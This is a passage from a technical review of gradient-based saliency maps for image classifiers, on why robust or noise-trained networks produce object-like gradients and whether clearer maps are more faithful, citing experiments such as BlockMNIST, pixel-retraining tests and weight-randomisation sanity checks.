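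Very few comparable figures seem to exist for noise-trained networks. Srinivas and colleagues' LPIPS results cover plain gradients, but a search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no numerical comparison of Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM maps between standard and noise-trained networks. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) covers both methods, but it smooths the explanations and does not compare networks trained with and without noise. In its examples, Integrated Gradients maps look less like the unsmoothed originals as σ increases.

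The plain-gradient results may not apply to Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to a late layer of the network, uses it to weight that layer's feature maps, and enlarges the weighted sum to the size of the image. In a ResNet-50, the last such layer is usually a 7 × 7 grid, which is too coarse to show pixel-level grain whether or not the network was trained with noise. If noise training changes a Grad-CAM map, it should change which regions are highlighted.

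## Why the gradients come to resemble objects

An exact formula for the input gradient of an ideal noise-trained classifier explains much of why the maps look like objects. But it doesn't apply to adversarial training, which produces similar maps without Gaussian noise. Researchers have proposed two broader explanations. One is that robust networks ignore changes that never occur in real images. The other is that they ignore patterns that help predict the class but that people can't see.

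### A difference between two denoised images

Let p(x|y) be the density of clean images of class y, and let t = x + ε be a noisy image. Adding noise blurs the density:

p_σ(t|y) = ∫ p(x|y) q(t − x) dx

where q is the density of the noise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, cross-entropy training on noisy images leads to the true class probabilities given t. By Bayes' rule, these are

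p_σ(y|t) = p(y) p_σ(t|y) / p_σ(t)

where p(y) is the frequency of the class and p_σ(t) is the density of all noisy images. This ideal model is the Bayes classifier for the blurred densities. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to t removes p(y), which doesn't depend on the image:

∇log p_σ(y|t) = ∇log p_σ(t|y) − ∇log p_σ(t)

The ideal gradient is therefore the score of class y minus the score of all images.

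Tweedie's formula, a classical result about Gaussian noise, turns each score into a picture. The derivative of q(t − x) with respect to t is q(t − x) multiplied by (x − t)/σ². Putting this into the integral and dividing by p_σ(t|y) gives

∇log p_σ(t|y) = (E[x | t, y] − t)/σ²

Here E[x | t, y] is the average of the clean images of class y that could have produced t, weighted by how probable each one is. In other words, it is the best denoised version of t for someone who knows the class. The score of all images has the same form without y, so t cancels in the subtraction:

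∇log p_σ(y|t) = (E[x | t, y] − E[x | t])/σ²

The ideal map is the denoised image given the class, minus the denoised image without it.

For example, suppose a noisy image is equally likely to show a gazelle or a horse. At one pixel, the gazelle images consistent with the noisy image have a dark horn with an average brightness of 0.2, while the horse images have sky with an average of 0.8. The average over both classes is 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the gradient of log p(gazelle) at that pixel is (0.2 − 0.5)/0.25 = −1.2, so darkening the pixel makes "gazelle" more probable. At a grass pixel with an average brightness of 0.4 for both classes, the gradient is zero.

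The formula keeps whatever distinguishes the class and cancels the rest. What remains is often the object, but if gazelles stand in grass more often than horses do, the two denoised images will differ in the grass as well. The formula also reproduces the noise-trained gradient of (1.6, 0.79) in the earlier two-feature example.

The noise level affects what the difference looks like. Under very strong noise, t hardly narrows down what the clean image could be, so the map approaches the average image of the class minus the average of all images, which is the same blur for every input. Under very weak noise, both denoised images are almost identical to t, and small errors in either can be larger than the difference between them. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, estimated this difference with diffusion models, described both problems and chose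 medium noise levels.

### Where the formula holds

A real network can have nearly the right probabilities and still have the wrong gradients, because a small, rapid ripple in the probabilities adds little to the loss but can change the gradients a lot. Logit gradients are even less constrained, because adding the same function h(x) to every logit adds ∇h(x) to every logit's gradient but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites that result to explain why it guides image generation with an adversarially trained classifier. The density formula therefore applies only to gradients of log probabilities, and even a perfect classifier's logit gradient maps could look like anything.

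The formula also holds best at noisy inputs, because the network was trained on them. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, so training almost never includes a nearly clean image. The ideal classifier has a definite gradient at clean images too, but the training loss does very little to make the real network match it there.

Averaging at test time moves the calculation back to noisy inputs. Let x₀ be the image to explain and t = x₀ + ε a noisy copy of it. If the base network f is ideal, the gradient of the smoothed classifier is

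∇p(x₀) = E[f(t)(E[x | t, y] − E[x | t])] / σ²

This is an average of differences between denoised images, with more weight on the copies for which the base network gives the class a high probability. Averaging also cancels ripples in the real network's gradient. Both effects could make the maps look better than noise training alone does, which would fit the additive effects that Smilkov and colleagues saw. The first effect should be strongest when the noise in the average matches the noise in training.

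SmoothGrad's noisy copies are far from the images a standard network was trained on, so we have no reason to expect the network's SmoothGrad map to be a difference between denoised images. The map's cleaner appearance must come from fluctuations in the gradients cancelling out when they are averaged.

### The alignment term in noise training

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, looked at how noise changes the training loss. As the noise variance grows, the blurred density spreads out according to the diffusion equation. Integrating by parts then gives, for small σ,

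noisy loss ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) E[∇log p_θ(y|x) · ∇log p(x|y)]

where p_θ is the network's output. The extra term is the average dot product between the network's gradient and the score of the correct class. Pang and colleagues call this gradient alignment and present it as evidence that robust training has something in common with training a generative model.

However, this term has the wrong sign to explain the resemblance. Training minimises the loss, so the term pushes the network's gradient towards minus the class score, as Pang and colleagues write. If that were the main effect, following the gradient of a class would make an image look less like the class, but Kaur and colleagues found that it made images look more like it.

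Integrating by parts once more shows that the term equals −(σ²/2) times the average sum of second derivatives of log p_θ(y|x), the same small-noise correction that led to Bishop's gradient penalty. For the ideal classifier, the average dot product equals the average squared length of ∇log p(y|x), which is never negative, so the ideal gradient already points partly along the class score. The resemblance to the class comes from fitting the labels, and the extra term determines how much noise training shortens the gradient.

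Pang and colleagues attribute the recognisable images more to noise training than to test-time averaging, because Kaur and colleagues still got such images with a single noisy copy per step. But that copy is still a noisy input, where the density formula holds best, so the result doesn't show that the gradient at the clean image would work equally well.

### Gradients along the image manifold

Real images make up a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers often assume that they lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along the surface might turn a dog's head or change the lighting, while moving off it produces something like television static.

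Srinivas and colleagues use this picture to explain the maps of all kinds of robust networks. At an image x, let P be the projection onto the tangent space, the flat space of directions along the manifold. Take small Gaussian noise u and let u_off be the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space. They measure off-manifold robustness by the ratio

ρ₁ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

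A small ρ₁ means that off-manifold changes account for little of the model's response to noise. They measure how far the gradient lies off the manifold by

ρ₂ = ‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Their first theorem states that the two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is close to ∇f(x)·u, whose average square is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. The same calculation with u_off gives σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part, so σ² cancels in the ratio. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. It shows that a robust network will have on-manifold gradients if its robustness is mainly off-manifold, but doesn't explain why training would produce that kind of robustness.

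Srinivas and colleagues argue informally that a gradient penalty mainly reduces a classifier's sensitivity to changes off the data manifold. The penalty treats all directions alike, but the ordinary loss doesn't, because classifying real images requires some sensitivity along the manifold. Reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy, while off-manifold sensitivity can be reduced without losing accuracy.

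A linear model with two pixels shows the argument at work. Let the first pixel equal the label, +1 or −1, and let the second always be 0. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On clean data, w₂ has no effect on the squared error, so standard training leaves it at whatever random value it started with. With noise, the average error is

(w₁ − 1)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

which is smallest at w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 1/(1 + σ²). At σ = 0.5, the useless weight is gone and the useful one is still 0.8. At σ = 2, the useful weight has dropped to 0.2 as well.

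A gradient map can lie on the image manifold and still not look like the object, because real images also include background. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal and a distractor. The distractor is the part that a mask can separate and that is statistically independent of the label, such as the background in photographs of cats and dogs taken in many different places. They prove in their second theorem that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on the manifold of the signal alone. In the proof, the distractor contributes equally to the score of every class, so it cancels in the same subtraction used for the density formula.

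The theorem depends on two strong assumptions. One is that the data contain a distractor, and many datasets have none in this sense. Srinivas and colleagues note that with a large and varied set of classes, the background may carry information about the class. So on ImageNet, even an ideal gradient may cover much of the background.

Second, in the proof, each class score is tangent to the manifold by definition. But Tweedie's formula shows that the score of a blurred density points from a noisy image back towards the clean ones, a direction mostly perpendicular to the manifold. Subtracting two class scores cancels the perpendicular part if the classes share a manifold nearby. If cats and dogs lie on separate manifolds, the difference can point from one to the other and needn't be tangent to either.

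Later work sometimes treats the explanation as settled. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) chooses adversarially trained networks partly on the grounds that off-manifold robustness forces their gradients to lie close to the manifold. But the first theorem is nearly a restatement of its own condition, and how far real robust networks meet that condition is still an open question.

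### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues investigated this question with the CIFAR-10 networks whose gradients they compared with a diffusion model's score. They trained an autoencoder to compress each image to 128 numbers and reconstruct it, then used it to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at every image. They perturbed images by a fixed amount, either within that space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

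As the regularisation became stronger, the gradient penalty, noise training and adversarial training all produced the same sequence. Srinivas and colleagues divide it into three regimes:

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate, but off-manifold changes still affect its output strongly. With little or no regularisation, they affect it more than on-manifold changes do.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and the similarity of its gradients to the score reaches its peak.
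- **Excessive robustness.** On-manifold sensitivity falls too, accuracy drops steeply with it, and the gradients look less like the score.

The informal argument predicted that accuracy would fall along with on-manifold sensitivity, so the observed fall is good support for it. But the name "Bayes-aligned" goes beyond what the experiment could test, because nobody has the Bayes classifier for CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for the Bayes classifier's gradient, and that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

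The condition measured is also weaker than the theorem's. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a 128-dimensional tangent space leaves 2,944 dimensions outside it. A random perturbation of fixed length is spread over all the dimensions of the space it is drawn from, so the mean squared response is proportional to the squared gradient length in that space divided by the number of dimensions. If a network responds equally to small perturbations of both kinds, its gradient has 2,944/128 = 23 times as much squared length off the manifold as on it, the same as a gradient in a random direction. To have even half of its squared length on the manifold, the network would need a typical on-manifold response almost five times the off-manifold one. A network can therefore be more sensitive to on-manifold perturbations than to off-manifold ones and still have a gradient that lies mostly off the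 manifold.

Another weakness is that the autoencoder can't fit all the fine detail of a photograph into 128 numbers, so much real detail probably counts as off-manifold. Part of the measured change may therefore be the loss of sensitivity to high spatial frequencies that Yin and colleagues found after noise training. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) avoids estimating a data manifold by studying the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. But the network's predictions define this set, so it may include images that no camera would produce.

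A gradient could have high LPIPS similarity to the score just by following edges anywhere in the picture, whether or not they matter to the class. Up to scale, the score is the change that a denoiser makes to the image. On a clean photograph, the denoiser mainly removes fine detail, so the score should look rather like an edge map. The ideal classifier's gradient doesn't have this component, because the image cancels when the score without the class is subtracted from the score given the class. A fairer target would therefore be the denoised image given the class minus the denoised image without it. It would also help to know how similar a plain edge detector's output is to the score.

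The similarity results for noise training come from the logit gradients of single networks, not the gradients of smoothed classifiers. The density explanation makes these results more surprising, because it does not constrain logits or behaviour at clean images.

Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal-distractor idea by placing the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and adding noise to either the letter or the digit. The standard network was more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The result supports the idea in a case where the distractor is known, but the experiment did not include a noise-trained network.

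### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The manifold explanation attributes the grain in a standard network's map to directions that are irrelevant to real images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that much of what standard networks respond to is real evidence. Standard training rewards anything that predicts the label, including faint patterns that mean nothing to people.

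They define a feature as any function F that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if E[yF(x)] is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation δ for each image:

E[min over δ of yF(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such features, because the adversary can reverse them.

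Some evidence comes from training on labels that look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each training image so that a standard network predicted a chosen target class, then labelled the image with that class. A slightly altered picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks only on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

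| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will get the test images wrong. The accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations contained patterns that predict the true classes. With random targets, a little visible evidence for the target class can leak into the images, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a small effect of this kind.

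They also tried the reverse, starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training image. Standard training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the images with a standard network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

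Ilyas and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best standard classifier has a gradient along Σ⁻¹μ, which heavily weights low-variance directions, even if the classes barely differ along them. Robust training mixes Σ with the identity matrix, and in the worst case over μ this brings the gradient closer to μ, the direction from one class to the other. Gaussian-noise training does much the same by replacing Σ with Σ + σ²I. In the two-feature example, noise training at σ = 0.5 reduces the angle between the gradient and μ from 83° to 21°.

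If the classes are sets of images, a gradient along μ looks like the difference between the average images of two classes. The theorem therefore explains why gradients would become more meaningful, but not why the map follows the particular dog in the photograph, because a linear model has the same gradient for every image.

Critics have mostly questioned how much of a network's vulnerability these features explain. Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that they explain all of it, and mention adversarial examples by Nakkiran that contain nothing a new network can learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small patterns entangled with visible ones, so they may be more interpretable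 than adversarial perturbations suggest. If so, some of the apparent noise in a standard network's map could be fragments of edges and textures that people would recognise in context.

### Does alignment make a network robust?

All these explanations run from robustness to recognisable gradients. Ganz and colleagues tested the opposite direction. They trained classifiers on clean images only and added a term that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction:

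loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ_c (1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x)))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and g_c(x) is the target gradient for class c. The simplest targets were r − x, which points from the image x towards r, where r was one arbitrary image of the class, the class average, or the nearest training image of the class. The most principled target was the difference between a diffusion model's scores with and without conditioning on the class, which is the same quantity as in the density formula. The diffusion model needs noisy inputs, so Ganz and colleagues had to assume that a clean image and its noisy version have similar class probabilities.

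They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack of 0.5 | Accuracy under attack of 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
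| Gradients towards the nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Gradients along the score difference | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

Increasing λ made the gradients look more aligned and the networks more robust. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, the score-difference method reached 66.0% accuracy under ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.0% for ℓ2 adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to existing adversarial training methods also raised accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

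So training for aligned gradients can clearly make a network robust, but it is less clear that the robustness comes from the content of those gradients. The direction of r − x changes slowly as x changes, so a network trained to follow it can't have a gradient that turns sharply between nearby training images. This smoothness alone could make the network robust. The success of the one-image target also suggests this explanation, since one arbitrary photograph is a poor guide to what a class looks like. A useful control would replace r with a fixed pattern of random noise for each class. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from smoothness, while if it failed, the content of the gradients would matter. The better results with the score difference suggest that content matters somewhat, although the targets may also differ in smoothness.

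### Where the explanations disagree

The clearest disagreement is over the grain in a standard network's map. If it consists of predictive patterns in the data, independently trained networks should share much of it. If it instead comes from ripples or from directions that the training images never constrained, it should vary between training runs, and averaging the gradients of several networks at the same clean image should remove it. The relabelling experiment shows that at least some of the sensitivity is to shared patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also found that architectures that learned better from one network's perturbations were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for that network. Adversarial bugs are evidence for the other possibility, so the grain is probably a mixture. Neither result shows how much each part contributes to an ordinary map, because both started from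 adversarial perturbations.

The explanations also differ on which inputs should give a noise-trained network its best-looking gradients. Under the density formula, these are inputs with noise at the σ used in training, and the ideal gradient changes with σ. Srinivas and colleagues compared all their CIFAR-10 networks with a score at one fixed noise level, so part of the peak in similarity could come from the training σ matching that level. This can't fully explain the peak, because it also appeared in networks trained with a gradient penalty or adversarial training, which have no σ to match.

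One experiment could address both problems. Researchers would take networks trained at several noise levels, compute the gradients of their log probabilities at clean and noisy images, and compare each gradient with the difference between the two denoised images at the matching σ. If the match is close only at noisy images, the density formula explains smoothed classifiers much better than it explains single noise-trained networks, and the resemblance at clean images would need one of the other explanations.

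## Whether a clearer map describes the model more faithfully

A map is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model's output depends on. Other properties of maps are easier to see, and a map can have all of them without being faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, separate the usual tests by what they measure:

- Complexity tests measure whether a map is sparse and easy to read.
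- Localisation tests measure whether the highlights fall inside a region that someone has marked as the object.
- Robustness tests measure whether the map stays the same when the image changes slightly.
- Faithfulness tests measure whether changing the highest-ranked pixels also changes the prediction most.

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the film. A faithful map would highlight the label, so it would fail a localisation test and a radiologist would call it wrong. A map that highlighted the lungs would pass the test and satisfy the radiologist, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the label.

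A plain gradient always correctly describes how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the image, because it is the derivative. It can mislead people who read more into it, since a pixel with a steep gradient may matter little over a larger change, as in the earlier sine example. Most users want to know about larger changes, or which parts of the image led to the prediction.

A map that accurately describes its own model may not be informative about another. In the earlier two-feature example, the noise-trained classifier's map was right about that classifier but wrong about the clean one.

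### Images with a known distractor

The best evidence that clearer maps are more faithful comes from images whose uninformative part is known in advance. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces a dataset of such images, BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other holds the same square pattern in every image. The block on top is chosen at random with equal probability.

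Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so neither relied on it. But the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage", in which a gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on images with the digit always on top, and the highlights on the square pattern disappeared.

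Shah and colleagues used a smaller dataset to show how leakage arises. Each example has ten inputs. The label, +1 or −1, appears in one of the first five positions, and every other input is 0. One perfect classifier adds up the first five inputs. Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, although only one of them holds evidence. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can also have equal gradients at these positions when it separates the classes by the largest margin. They also found equal gradients in a trained network with 10,000 hidden units.

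These gradients are accurate, since increasing the value at an empty position would raise the score. They show where evidence could change the prediction, so a user who wants to know where the image already contains evidence will misread them.

An attacker can exploit the empty positions too. If the label is +1 and the attacker subtracts 0.35 from each of the five inputs, the sum falls from 1 to −0.75 and the prediction flips. A classifier that ignores any input between −0.35 and 0.35, and counts only the excess over 0.35, still scores 0.30 after the same attack. Its gradient on the original example is 1 at the occupied position and 0 at the empty ones. Shah and colleagues found this kind of gradient when they trained a network against attacks of that size.

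Neither Shah and colleagues nor Srinivas and colleagues, in their experiment with a letter next to each digit, tested a noise-trained network. Shah and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on standard networks, with σ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and it still highlighted the square pattern. Averaging can only remove what varies between noisy copies, so it leaves the gradient of a sum unchanged, because that gradient is the same everywhere.

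The density formula predicts that the gradient of an ideal noise-trained classifier's log-odds would be the difference between the denoised example given label +1 and the denoised example given label −1, divided by σ². For an example from the ten-input data with +1 in the first position, the most plausible examples with label −1 have their −1 in one of the four empty positions, so the values at those positions don't cancel.

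| Training noise σ | Gradient at the occupied position | Gradient at each empty position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Noise training should therefore reduce leakage here without removing it, and more noise makes the leakage worse. On BlockMNIST, the formula predicts a map without leakage. The square pattern remains recognisable under moderate noise, so both denoised images contain it in the same place and it cancels out. The formula may not hold for real networks at clean images, so both predictions need testing.

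### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

For ordinary photographs, nobody knows which pixels the map should highlight. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether high-ranked pixels carry more information about the label than low-ranked ones:

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the size of the trained network's gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with the rest set to zero.
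3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. Standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet gave negative differences when k was below 40%, so their low-ranked pixels were more informative than their high-ranked ones. Standard fully connected networks did no better than random on Fashion-MNIST but gave positive differences on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarially trained networks gave positive differences on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training increased the differences.

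The pattern also held for other architectures. With k at 20%, the differences for standard DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 networks were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarially trained versions reached about 15.

This test measures where a new network can find information about the label, which may not be where the original network found it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume both networks learn the same features. The assumption is doubtful for the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. If such a pattern extends over many pixels, keeping only a tenth of them could destroy it, and the new network would fail even if the original map was correct.

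The mask may also bias the test towards maps that look like objects. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the shape of the retained area may reveal the class regardless of what the pixels contain. BlockMNIST is better evidence because its answer doesn't depend on retraining, but it is a much simpler task.

### The same probabilities with different logit gradients

The density explanation already ran into the problem that logit gradients can change while the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove it in two lines by adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit:

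exp(z_k + g) / Σ_j exp(z_j + g) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) = p_k

∇(z_k + g) = ∇z_k + ∇g

The factor exp(g) cancels in the first line, while ∇g in the second can be anything.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on a VGG-19 network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, logit-based heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps based on softmax probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that, even without an attacker, two ordinary training runs could in principle end with the same probabilities but different logit gradients.

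| Gradient | Changes when g is added? |
|---|---|
| One logit | Yes |
| One logit, averaged over noisy copies | Yes |
| Difference between two logits | No |
| Probability, log probability or cross-entropy loss | No |
| Probability, averaged over noisy copies | No |

Noise training does not solve the problem. For small noise, its penalty depends only on how the logit gradients differ between classes, so ∇g drops out of it. A penalty on the logit gradients themselves would restrict ∇g.

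Probability gradients escape the shift, but the small, fast ripples described earlier can still change them a lot.

Smoothing the probabilities protects against both problems. Suppose the probabilities from two base networks never differ by more than η. The earlier formula for the slope, E[s f(x + ε)]/σ, implies that the gradients of their smoothed versions differ in length by at most

η E|s| / σ ≈ 0.8η / σ

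With η = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.0016. The base network's outputs therefore constrain the exact gradient of a smoothed classifier in a way they don't constrain a plain gradient. This makes the smoothed classifier's gradient more faithful, but only as an explanation of the smoothed classifier.

One reply to the logit-shift argument is that ordinary training doesn't produce a random g. Standard networks' logit gradients do have some structure, which Srinivas and Fleuret try to explain. They treat each logit as the log density of images of its class, up to a constant, and suggest that the gradients look meaningful when this implied density resembles the real one. Their tests support this idea, but the idea also means that a logit map could describe the network's implied model of images more than what determines the class it predicts.

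Shah and colleagues' retraining results are a stronger reply, because they repeated the test with gradients of the cross-entropy loss, which g cannot affect. Adversarially trained networks again did much better than standard ones. The shift can make logit maps misleading, but it doesn't explain that difference. For a single prediction, the gradient of the difference between the top two logits is a sensible choice, because the shift doesn't affect it and it doesn't automatically shrink towards zero when the network is confident.

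### Clear maps that barely depend on the weights

A map can look convincing even when it contains little information about the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. Their networks included Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

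Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, even after every layer was random. Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, which makes its maps sharp. These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, probably because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately.

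In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially. So although the results show that a clear picture is not evidence of faithfulness, they don't show that SmoothGrad ignores the model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network and a trained one may both respond to it, and similar maps could both be right. They designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for an untrained network, but only the relevant one for a network trained on the task.

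Binder and colleagues raise two further objections. One concerns SSIM, a measure of image similarity that Adebayo and colleagues used along with rank correlation. Part of SSIM is

(2 cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as passing. A noisy map therefore gets a good score whether or not it depends on the weights. This matters for comparing standard and noise-trained networks, because a standard network's grainier map could score better purely because of its grain.

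Their other objection is that randomising the weights near the output leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising some layers were still clearly correlated, because skip connections carry signals past the random layers.

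Guided Backprop also beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced patches of the image with blurred ones and checked whether the maps had predicted the change in output. This shows that randomisation tests can't rank methods by faithfulness, though it doesn't make Guided Backprop reliable, since an edge detector might also do well if edges matter to the network. Randomisation tests are more useful for finding maps that don't change at all, but someone still has to check whether the correct map should have changed.

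*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified was sensitive to the weights. It also suggests that randomising the weights can make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a large change in a clean map may partly be a change in how noisy the map is.

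### What smoothing after training costs

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure clarity and faithfulness on the same scale. Their measure of complexity is the expected frequency, the average spatial frequency of a map weighted by its power:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω. EF is higher for grainy maps than for smooth ones. The calculation uses the ranks of the gradient sizes instead of the sizes themselves, so that a few extreme pixels don't dominate.

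One measure of faithfulness is the explanation gap between the original network f and f̃, the smoother function that a method such as SmoothGrad implicitly explains. The gap is the squared distance between ∇f and ∇f̃, added up over images. Since f̃ is often unavailable, the difference in EF between the plain-gradient map and the method's map is used as a proxy.

The study compared simple convolutional networks with ReLU units to networks with softplus units, which round off ReLU's kink at zero. It also measured two pretrained ImageNet models, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

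| Network | EF, plain gradient | EF, SmoothGrad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU (Imagenette) | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, softplus (Imagenette) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad reduced the EF by 27% and created a correspondingly large gap. The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother still and had no gap, because it was the network's own gradient. On the pretrained models, SmoothGrad changed little by this measure.

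Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that changing the network can give simpler maps without losing faithfulness. This holds when each map is judged against its own network, but the softplus network's map doesn't explain the ReLU network. The same would apply to noise training, which this comparison doesn't cover. If a noise-trained network behaves like the softplus one, SmoothGrad should change its maps less than it changes a standard network's.

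The proxy is a weak measure of faithfulness. Flipping a plain-gradient map from left to right would leave its EF unchanged and its gap at zero, although the map would highlight the wrong pixels. The gap can show that a method has changed a map's texture, but even a gap near zero doesn't show that the map is right.

How faithful a map is also depends on which model it is meant to explain. For a smoothed classifier, a SmoothGrad map with matching settings should be faithful apart from sampling error, while the base network's own gradient would be unfaithful.

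### Removing pixels from different models

A common faithfulness test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with grey, blur or noise and measures how quickly the model's score falls. It can be useful for comparing two maps of one model. When the test compares a standard network with a noise-trained one, it also measures how robust each network is to damaged images.

These invented figures show how that could reverse the result.

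| Accuracy | Standard network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95% | 90% |
| 10% of pixels removed at random | 40% | 85% |
| Top-ranked 10% removed | 30% | 60% |

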